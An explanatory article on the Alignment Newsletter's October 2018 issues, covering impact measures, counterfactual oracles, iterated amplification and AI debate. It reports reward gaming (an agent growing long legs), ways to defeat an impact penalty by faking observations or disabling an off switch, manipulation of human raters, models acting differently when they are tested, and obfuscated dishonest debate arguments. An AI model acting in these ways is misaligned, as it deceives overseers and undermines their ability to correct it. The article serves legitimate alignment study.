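# The Alignment Newsletter in October 2018: amplification, debate and the launch of the Alignment Forum

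## The newsletter and its five October issues

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people who make and use them intend. Builders don't write out a learning system's behaviour rule by rule, but train it with a signal of how well it is doing, such as labels on data, a numerical reward or a person's judgement. The real objective is often too complicated to write down, so they use an easier proxy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warned in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that this can lead to poor performance or misaligned behaviour. In *Alignment Newsletter #28*, Shah (2018) described an example from the researcher David Ha, who let a simulated agent alter its own body while it learned to reach a goal. The agent grew legs so long that it could reach the goal by falling forward. This did little harm in a simulation, but such failures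 are more serious when a system acts in the world, or when the task is so complicated that the people in charge cannot tell a good result from one that merely scores well.

Rohin Shah was then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that members take turns finding and circulating new papers. Shah already summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it all himself. He wrote the digest for his colleagues for just under two months, then made it public. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient. A week later the newsletter had 141 subscribers, and by issue #30, at the end of October, it had 653.

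By then Shah had help. Richard Ngo, who was moving into AI safety engineering, volunteered in September to write summaries on a range of topics. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, joined soon after and covered robustness and uncertainty.

Each issue opened with its highlights, the items Shah thought most worth reading. The rest followed by category, from technical alignment through strategy and policy to general progress in AI. An item might get a summary, a summary with a signed opinion, or only its title. Shah came to think the opinions were the key feature, because people write papers about ideas they already believe are important, and a reader who did not do the work can correct for that bias. Ngo's note in #28 on a paper about curiosity is typical. An agent rewarded for seeing surprising things will sit in front of a television changing channels, so Nikolay Savinov and colleagues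 proposed rewarding it for reaching states many steps away from those it has already visited. Ngo liked the idea but thought an agent given a sheet of paper might draw on it forever, because a page full of ink is many steps away from a blank one.

Rosie Campbell, Shah's colleague at CHAI, recommended the newsletter in *Ai Newsletters* (2018) for its summaries and "thoughtful opinions", and pointed readers short of time to the highlights. But Shah avoided strongly criticizing any particular piece of research, and he often left out good work in agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it should reason and decide, because he found it hard to understand. The October issues are therefore a better guide to the machine learning side of alignment than to the theoretical side. Issues #26 and #28 each list a single title under agent foundations, with no summary.

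By September 2019, eight people were writing summaries and could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). By May 2022, the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah's index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), ends with #173, which is dated 21 July 2022 in the audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

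The October issues came out about a week apart. GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative front end for the discussion site LessWrong, lists #26 on 2 October, #27 at 1:10 a.m. on 9 October (probably still the evening of the 8th in California) and #28 on 15 October. Issue #31 followed on Monday 5 November, so if the weekly schedule held, #29 and #30 came out around 22 and 29 October.

### Sorting the problems of safety

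The first highlight of #26 was a blog post in which Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means making the system's behaviour match what its operator really wants, which includes avoiding side effects and not creating dangerous sub-agents. Robustness means staying within safe limits under bad conditions, such as hostile inputs or situations unlike the training data (distributional shift), by either avoiding failures or recovering from them. Assurance means that people monitor the system while it runs, for example with tools that make its workings interpretable, and enforce limits on it, for example by being able to interrupt it.

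Ngo thought this was an improvement on an earlier DeepMind scheme that had only specification and robustness. He liked that it separates the properties people want an AI to have from the mechanisms that limit the damage if it lacks them. But he worried about scalability, since a method that keeps a human-level system safe may fail on a superintelligent one. He thought this was a core concern in agent foundations and iterated amplification but not in the new scheme. Shah disagreed because he saw scalability as a criterion for solutions, and the post was a classification of problems.

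Shah's reply seems right about classification, but it doesn't resolve Ngo's practical worry. A laboratory could do good work under all three headings and still end up with methods that stop working as systems improve.

Ngo also wanted to classify one problem differently. Suppose a robot trained in a warehouse goes to work in a hospital. If it drops boxes there, its skill has failed to carry over, which is a robustness problem. If it stacks the boxes neatly across a fire exit, its skill has carried over but the goal has not. Ngo counted this second kind of failure as a specification problem, and he expected it to matter more as systems get smarter and take on tasks further from their training. Shah thought either classification made sense. In the same issue, he went through the research topics of a fellowship from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, which fell under reward learning, reliability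 and interpretability. He started redrawing the categories to his own taste and noticed that the result was close to DeepMind's three.

Side effects, which DeepMind had classified under specification, came up again in Victoria Krakovna's comparison of two impact measures, which are penalties that discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The two were relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner had proposed shortly before. Both use as their baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses in the agent's ability to pursue various other goals. Relative reachability is based on which states of the world the agent could still bring about, and by default it penalises only losses.

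A made-up example shows why the last difference matters. Suppose the agent's ability to get other things done scores 0.5 if it does nothing. Breaking something useful lowers the score to 0.3, so either rule gives a penalty of 0.2. Disabling its own off switch raises the score to 0.9, because an agent that nobody can switch off can do more. Counting changes in both directions gives a penalty of 0.4 for this, while counting only losses gives none. Krakovna pointed out that relative reachability could easily be changed to count both. The defaults differ because relative reachability is meant to avoid crippling the agent, while attainable utility preservation is meant to rule out catastrophes.

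Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found a possible way round Turner's measure. The agent could build a device that feeds it exactly the observations it would have had if it had done nothing. The measured impact would then be close to zero, and the agent could maximise whatever it liked. Turner answered that this would be caught by a further check, which allows an action only if it improves the agent's prospects on its assigned goal compared with doing nothing. Turner believed that at least one step in building the device would fail this test. That holds only if the check is applied to small enough steps, so the scheme's safety depends on how finely the agent's actions are divided.

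Issue #27 covered decision theory and few-shot goal inference. In few-shot goal inference, a robot might have to work out what counts as success from a handful of pictures of a finished job, so that its builders don't have to write a reward by hand. Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a two-part post on decision theory on 4 and 9 October. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) rates it by how things are likely to stand given that one has taken it. The ratings differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. Demski argued for the claim in his title, "A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT". The second part is the only agent foundations title in #28.

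### Attackers who follow the rules, and goals nobody listed

The only highlight of #28 was a paper by Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. Most research on them assumed that the attacker starts from a given image and may make only changes too small for a person to notice. In mathematical terms, the altered image stays inside a small ball around the original. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone would attack a real system that way. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can usually submit any picture, and sometimes can use an unaltered one that the model already misclassifies.

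The paper went on to argue that many defences make systems less secure. Training a model to resist tiny changes often lowers its accuracy on normal inputs, which are far more common. In an invented example, a filter sees a million uploads, a thousand of them from attackers. A new defence cuts the successful attacks from 900 to 500 but raises the error rate on everything else from 2 to 3 per cent. It has stopped 400 attacks and added almost 10,000 ordinary mistakes, some of which attackers can find and reuse. Comparing these totals would mislead if one successful attack did more harm than thousands of ordinary errors, but that would not undermine the paper's main request, that researchers describe a realistic attacker before they claim to have stopped one. The paper also called for attacks that preserve an image's content but can visibly alter it, and for robustness to transformations the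 model has not seen before.

Hendrycks, who summarised the paper for Shah, called it his favourite of the year and a good answer to press coverage and laboratory publicity that treated adversarial examples as a sign of doom. He allowed that invisibility matters in some cases, such as when a person alters their own photographs so that Facebook's face detection fails but friends see nothing odd. He regarded much of the existing work as a simplified subproblem, worth solving on the way to realistic ones. Later evidence supported the paper. In 2019 Gilmer and Hendrycks cited results in which training against tiny perturbations had made image classifiers more vulnerable to artificial fog.

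Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed a different unrealistic assumption. A robot that learns what a person wants usually picks from a list of possible objectives its designers wrote in advance. Suppose the list for a robot arm has only two entries, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop, and the person keeps pushing the arm to keep a cup upright. A standard system infers that the person cares about the table or the laptop, whichever fits the pushes slightly better. Bobu and colleagues noticed that no entry on the list explains the pushes well, and that the robot can detect this.

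Their method uses a number, β, that measures how rational the person appears. In the usual model, if one correction is better than another by one unit of reward, the odds that the person chooses the better one are e^β to 1. When β is 5, the odds are about 148 to 1, so the robot can learn a great deal from a single push. It learns almost nothing when β is 0.1, because the odds are then about 1.1 to 1. The robot estimates β together with the objective. If the true objective is on the robot's list, some entry explains the corrections well and the estimate of β is high. If it is missing, the person looks erratic under every entry, so the estimate is low and the robot learns little from the corrections. The robot cannot tell from a low β whether the person is careful but has an unlisted goal or is clumsy and has a listed one. Caution suits both cases, but the method cannot supply the missing goal.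 The researchers tested the method with real people correcting a robotic arm.

The same issue lists the title of Google's paper on BERT near the bottom, without a summary or opinion. BERT is a language model that is first trained on large amounts of plain text and then adapted to particular tasks. In October 2018 a well-read safety researcher could reasonably treat the paper as a minor item, though pretraining on text later became the foundation of the chatbots that most alignment research now studies.

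### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Armstrong's post of 10 October, which Shah summarised in #28, is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People act on an oracle's answers, so the answer becomes one of the causes of the thing it describes, even though the oracle can look harmless because it takes no actions itself.

In ordinary machine learning, a system takes an input x and learns a function f so that f(x) is close to the outcome y. If people read the system's prediction z and respond to it, the outcome depends on both x and z, so y = g(x, z).

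Suppose a city publishes a daily forecast of how many cars will cross a bridge. Without a forecast, 900 would cross. For every two cars in the forecast, one driver takes another route, so a forecast of z cars leads to y = 900 − z/2 cars crossing. A system trained only on data from before the forecasts existed predicts 900. When the city publishes that forecast, 450 drivers stay away and only 450 cars cross, so the forecast is wrong by 450. Only a forecast of 600 would be right, because 300 drivers would go elsewhere and 600 cars would cross. A forecast z that comes true when published, so that z = g(x, z), is called a fixed point.

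In Shah's summary, the ordinary system settles on a fixed point, since its error is smallest there. This happens in the bridge example if the city uses each day's count as the next forecast: the numbers run 900, 450, 675, 562.5, 619 and close in on 600. Shah was not sure that this would happen in general, and a small change to the example gives some reason to doubt it. If drivers react more strongly, so that y = 900 − 1.5z, the fixed point is 360. Starting close to it, at 400, the forecasts go 300, 450, 225, 562.5, 56, moving further away each time. A system that averaged all its past counts would still settle at 360, so convergence depends on how the system learns as well as on how people react.

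Shah treated a second difficulty as the main one. The ordinary system never receives z as an input, because z is its own output. Its records for the bridge show the same x every day next to counts of 450, 675 and 562.5, with nothing to explain the difference. The system has to find some complicated pattern that happens to fit, perhaps in the weather or the day of the week. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy of preferring simpler explanations does not easily fix it, because the simple and true explanation is missing from the data.

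In Shah's account, a counterfactual oracle treats its own prediction as a variable. It can use past forecasts and counts to learn that y = 900 − z/2, then find the z that minimizes the gap between z and y. The gap is |1.5z − 900|, which is zero at 600. With drivers who react more strongly, it is |2.5z − 900|, which is zero at 360. The oracle finds both values directly, without the swings.

Scoring a system on accuracy alone still doesn't always favor the better outcome. If ten of a bank's customers withdraw their savings when the forecast is below fifty withdrawals, and five hundred do when it is fifty or more, then forecasts of ten and five hundred are both fixed points with zero error. The accuracy score therefore doesn't favor ten withdrawals over a bank run. Shah's summary said manipulative predictions were possible but unlikely. The problem in the bank example can arise without manipulation,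 because both forecasts get a perfect score. Shah noted that this summary contained more of his own interpretation than usual, and he was surprised that the ordinary approach did so well in a setting nobody had designed it for.

### The last two issues

Adversarial examples came up again in #29, a week after Gilmer and colleagues had questioned the point of much of that research.

Issue #30 included an older paper, *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018). It set out a common mathematical framework for neural networks that work on graphs, where nodes stand for things and edges for the relations between them. An inductive bias is an assumption in a learning system's design that makes it favour some solutions over others. The assumption built into a graph network is that the world consists of objects and relations. The network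 applies the same small functions to every node and every edge, so one that has learned how three balls on springs move can, in principle, run on six. The hope is that such networks will achieve combinatorial generalisation, the ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts.

A week later, *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) included Ngo's summary of a benchmark by Charles Packer, Katelyn Gao and colleagues. The benchmark tested whether agents cope when the settings of a simple simulated environment change, sometimes beyond anything in training. Ngo welcomed it but thought it measured something closer to robustness against disturbances than the generalisation in the graph networks paper.

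Shah also summarised the amplification paper in #30, after OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) had announced the method on 22 October. Iterated amplification trains a model on a person's answers. The person produces each answer by splitting the question into parts and having the current model answer them. No item in #28 and no summary in #26 covers debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October, at about the time #30 went out, and Shah reported its launch in #31 the following Monday.

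## Iterated amplification: training on tasks too hard for a person to judge

A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, so both tasks provide a training signal. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on tasks that have neither signal, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's public transport. Nobody can write a formula that scores a transport plan correctly. A person can't draw up an ideal plan for the AI to copy, and may not be able to tell which of two plans is better. Testing each plan by building it and seeing how the finished transport system performs would take about ten years.

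Training on an easier proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, could lead a system to create false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues proposed that the AI system should help the person judge. Someone who can't compare two transport plans directly can ask the system which is cheaper and which would serve more passengers, then weigh the answers. If those questions are still too hard, the person can split them further.

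Shah explained iterated amplification by first describing an enormous tree of people. Each person splits a question and passes the parts on, until the parts are easy enough to answer directly. If every question splits into ten and the tree is six levels deep, the bottom level has a million questions. Iterated amplification replaces everyone below the person at the top with copies of the current model.

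### The training loop

The paper calls the person H and the model X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer. The system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records until it can imitate H's part: which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers.
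3. H′ takes over H's role and works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
4. X trains on these questions and final answers, so that it can answer in one go, without subquestions.

The last step, distillation, trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system. H′ saves the person's time. It needs far fewer examples than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

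A small version of one of the paper's tasks shows how X improves. Eight people pass a parcel around according to a fixed list: 1 hands it to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The parcel starts with person 1, and the question is who has it after four passes. H can look up single passes on the list and splits longer questions in half.

In the first round X is untrained, so H can only answer questions about two or three passes. For two passes from person 1, H looks up that 1 passes to 4 and 4 passes to 2, and answers 2. For two passes from person 2, the answer is 5. X trains on many answers like these, from many different lists, until it can read a new list and answer two-pass questions alone.

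In the second round, H returns to the original question and asks X where the parcel is two passes after person 1. X answers 2. H then asks where it is two passes after person 2. X answers 5, which H correctly gives as the final answer. X then trains on four-pass answers until it can answer such questions directly. A third round would reach eight passes and a fifth would reach 32. In practice the rounds overlap, because all four processes run at the same time.

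Mistakes on short questions also carry over to longer ones. If X gets 95 per cent of two-pass questions right and its errors are independent, H gets both of the answers it needs for a four-pass question about 90 per cent of the time. Even if X copied H perfectly from then on, accuracy would fall to 44 per cent at 32 passes, or to 85 per cent if X had started at 99 per cent. X therefore has to be almost perfect on short questions before it can do well on long ones. In the experiments, accuracy rose first on the short questions and later on the long ones.

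### The likeness to Expert Iteration

The loop resembles Expert Iteration, the method used to train DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network picks out promising moves, and a search procedure uses them to look further ahead. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network is trained to imitate it. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. In amplification, H working with copies of X takes the place of the search.

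Expert Iteration has an outside check on its progress, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Amplification uses no external reward, so what counts as a good answer depends on how the person splits questions and combines the results. For a transport plan, this includes value judgements, such as how much extra the city should pay to shorten some people's journeys. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these values along with the skill. X would also learn any consistent mistake in the person's judgement, and nothing in the loop would correct it.

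### Five puzzles and a scripted expert

In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote a program that split each question correctly, and used it in place of a real person as H. They chose five puzzles with known solutions so that they could check X's answers, but they didn't train X on the solutions.

| Task | What X had to find | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items | 7,000 |
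| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over every six-digit binary string that fits a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a given point's group, in a network of 64 points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

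The script often split questions in a very simple way. For wildcard search, it replaced the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, asked X for the sum in each case, and added the two answers. Repeating this split until no asterisks remained would take 64 lookups for a pattern with six asterisks, so X had to learn to give the total directly.

X was a Transformer, the type of neural network that today's language models use. It took in each puzzle as a set of facts and then answered many questions about it. Processing the facts once and reusing the result for all the questions made training about ten times faster. H′ was also a Transformer, but it received only questions and answers, not the whole puzzle. The researchers wanted this restriction because a person should be able to split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it. Training began with puzzles of size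 8, and the size increased towards 64 each time X reached 85 per cent accuracy on its training answers.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on correct answers with ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the same puzzles with no more than 24,000 calls to the script, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It needed less work from the expert because H′ and the copies of X produced the huge number of answers that X trained on.

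This was a meaningful result because the training loop could easily have been unstable. X learned from a target that changed as X did, without being given correct answers. But the puzzles can't show whether people can split up real tasks, because the script already contained a correct way to split every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. They had also chosen the mix of training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear, and somebody would have to work out such a mix for transport planning.

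OpenAI described the idea as in its "very early stages" and planned to bring in real people later. Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of how amplification works and recommended reading it in full, but he pointed out that it covered one training method and left out much of Christiano's thinking. When the paper was later added to the Alignment Forum's sequence on amplification, Shah reprinted his summary and opinion.

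### Yudkowsky's challenges

The method depends on a person and several copies of X doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues thought this was likely, since organisations often outperform individuals and copies of a model should be easier to manage than employees. The copies have no office politics, and they can work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel. They also don't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one.

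Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had written objections in March 2018, and Christiano had replied to them point by point. Yudkowsky asked how a crowd of agents, each working for a single day and starting with only arithmetic, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. An agent might learn algebra by the evening, but it would never understand the invention. He thought the crowd could succeed only by carrying out instructions that none of its members understood, like clerks working through a computer program by hand.

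This would also undermine the case for safety, because people's good intentions can't guide a system if each person handles only a few symbols and nobody knows what the whole is doing. Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming good parts make a good whole. He thought systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing the problem, and repeat. He agreed that the crowd might unknowingly run a harmful optimiser, and that the method would then have achieved nothing.

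Christiano's answer makes the goal clearer, but each participant sees only a small step, so it isn't obvious who would notice if the steps added up to a harmful optimiser.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve a little when it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to imitate the longer run, then repeat the process. If the original network's moves would eventually stop improving with more running time, so would its successors' moves, and there would be no way to tell without the rules of Go to score them. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a serious limit, because he expected people with enough time to reach good enough answers.

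In another objection, about distillation, Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. An inexact copy might also do something extra. For example, an AI system asked for a program that solves Rubik's cubes might write one that does so but also uses the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. No number of tests on cubes would reveal the transmissions.

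Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He wanted a stronger overseer to examine the weaker model's internal workings for unwanted effects, along with separate techniques to prevent the worst behaviour. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. The puzzle experiments tested neither, so even complete success at splitting tasks would have left much of his safety plan unfinished.

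Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had one. He still found Christiano's thinking exciting and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought most of the difficulties were real, but that other approaches to alignment faced them too. Shah worried most about the limits on ability and about imperfect imitation. He suspected many important tasks don't split easily, and hoped experiments would settle the matter, as Christiano had suggested.

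### Ought's experiments with people

The non-profit Ought worked on the question under the name factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by dividing it among people who each see only a small part. Andreas Stuhlmüller presented the project in a spring 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Christiano was on Ought's board at the time.

That autumn, programmers tried a simple test of the idea. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. This doesn't rule out amplification, which only requires a group to do better than one person who has ten minutes, even if someone who has all day would do better still.

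Ought later moved from producing answers to evaluating them, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Ought (2020) describes an experiment in which an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

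The judges had not read the reviews, and they did no better than chance when they saw a claim with no evidence. With two levels of argument, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. With two other reasonable settings, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

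When judges reject a claim because of one weak step, true claims with long arguments are more likely to be rejected. The two-level arguments had about four steps on average. If judges pass a sound step 85 per cent of the time, they will accept about half of the true claims with four steps, but only 4 per cent of those with twenty. Ought expected larger trees to work better because each step would be simpler. The experiment didn't establish this, since it didn't show a significant difference between one level of argument and two. This is the most important gap in the results for amplification, because the method relies on many levels.

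One of the mistakes shows why splitting can fail. It involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, for instance because one character was a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered through the text, and no short quotation was enough to refute the claim.

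Ought's results show that judges with very little context can catch some bad arguments, but they don't show that people can split up hard problems in general. Factory production lines show that some work divides well. A method for supervising AI on every kind of task also has to handle work that doesn't, because a single part that nobody can split may spoil the final answer.

### Supervising language models in 2025 and 2026

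Christiano was still relatively optimistic about amplification in August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He expected some of its subproblems to matter for other approaches even if amplification wasn't the answer. MIRI's researchers thought his proposals only hid the central difficulty, but he wasn't yet convinced that there was a deep central difficulty.

Researchers now use the name "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. The basic problem hasn't changed since 2018. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that developers can find and fix faults when a person can read a record of what a model did and see what was wrong. They lose this check when the model is smarter than its overseers.

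*Alignment is not solved* reports that one team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is difficult to say exactly what makes an answer good, and made little progress. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning. The same explanation would be a problem for amplification, though the team didn't directly test splitting questions. If extra thought doesn't improve the answers, a person working with several copies of a model will do no better than one copy, and the model will have nothing to learn from them. The result may reflect the available labels more than the tasks that matter most, since people can't easily label tasks that are beyond them.

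By November 2026 Christiano was head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The 2018 paper had warned of a related problem, giving the example of a system that manipulates people into giving high ratings.

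Later that month, Christiano discussed possible remedies in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the intended task) to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hoped AI systems would find a solution themselves while AI progress was speeding up. People would then have to decide whether to trust a solution they might not be able to check unaided.

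## Debate: having two AI systems argue before a human judge

When OpenAI announced iterated amplification in October 2018, it compared the method with debate, which its researchers had proposed in May for the same kind of task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) said in *AI safety via debate* that they had found the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

Two AI systems each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go programs did. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards a user can ask a question and take the first answer.

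The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the winning strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Neither side has to lie, because both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues believed that experiments would have to show whether the claim holds for human judges. They also worried that training might cycle. Both systems could become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to whichever copy starts lying again.

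### A debate about prime numbers

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all sixteen.

Alice has to say how her seven primes divide between the two halves of the range. She claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second count. She claims that one of these two primes is 13 or 14 and the other is 15 or 16. Bob challenges the claim about 15 and 16, so Alice has to name the prime, and she picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

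Alice's figures had to add up, so after giving a false total she had to make another false claim at every split. If she had given the correct total of six, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. Four splits were enough for 16 numbers. Twenty would be enough for about a million, and the judge would still check only one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to estimate how much debate could expand the range of problems a judge can settle. They imagined a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, this judge can settle problems in the class P. If one system offers an argument to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.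 If two systems debate each other perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The difference comes from the opponent's replies. H(q, x) means that the judge accepts argument x on question q. With one system, the judge says yes if some argument x is convincing, or ∃x H(q, x). With a reply y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has an argument that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. Each further move adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without human biases.

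### Judging a digit from a few pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could fake a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones.

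The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. They had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move to get close to perfect play.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins if the liar can change digit | Honest side's wins if the liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

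When the liar had to commit to a digit, the judge chose between only two digits, which is easier than choosing among ten. To offset this, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won the image if it won any of those games. The improvement is therefore a real advantage for honesty, and it was largest when the liar couldn't change its claim partway through.

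The experiment leaves out the hardest part of a debate in words, which is that any statement might be false. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes an informal game that came closer to such a debate. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a third person who couldn't see it. They could say anything, and each could reveal one real pixel. The honest player tended to win, and the staff usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. Vaniver, a forum writer, tried OpenAI's debate games and became more optimistic about the method, but worried that it worked only because these were toy examples. Shah (2018) highlighted Vaniver's post in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*.

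### One path through the tree

In issue #34 of the Alignment Newsletter (November 2018), Shah described amplification and debate as two ways of using the same tree of arguments. Each point in the tree rests on smaller considerations, which rest on even smaller ones. Amplification trains a model to split points and combine the answers. In debate, the opponents choose one path down the tree, and a human evaluates it.

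Debate can save a lot of work by following a single path. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice's best move is to name the best destination, and the debate needs only two moves. Amplification has to combine comparisons, for example in a knockout tournament, which would take ten rounds. Amplification also relies on a person to think of useful subquestions, while a debater can learn to find objections no person would have thought of. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification could gain the same advantage if its developers trained the part that asks subquestions as an opponent.

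Evan Hubinger of MIRI later proposed combining debate with amplification. Each debater would be a person working with a copy of the model. The model would learn to imitate their joint output, as in amplification, and would also earn a reward when its side won. Developers could phase out either signal during training, ending with pure amplification or pure debate.

One difficulty is that the people wouldn't be playing to win, and might distort the model's advice. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. But if a player plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, an adviser should recommend paper half the time. Similarly, even if honesty is the best strategy for a debater, it might not be the best advice to give one.

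In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguished outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one) from inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). Debate is mainly a proposal for a better objective, so Hubinger paired it with transparency tools that people could use to check inside a model for signs of deception.

### Flaws that neither side can find

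Bob won the debate about primes because he knew which count was false at each split. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that an honest debater often doesn't know which claim is false.

Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers found remedies for many of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the system that made the statement, and the copy's answers couldn't depend on which meaning had since become convenient. But the researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

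Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it has no prime factors can split the claim into two parts, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

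Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments were harder to spot. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument is likely to contain several useful falsehoods, and even the debater doesn't know where they are.

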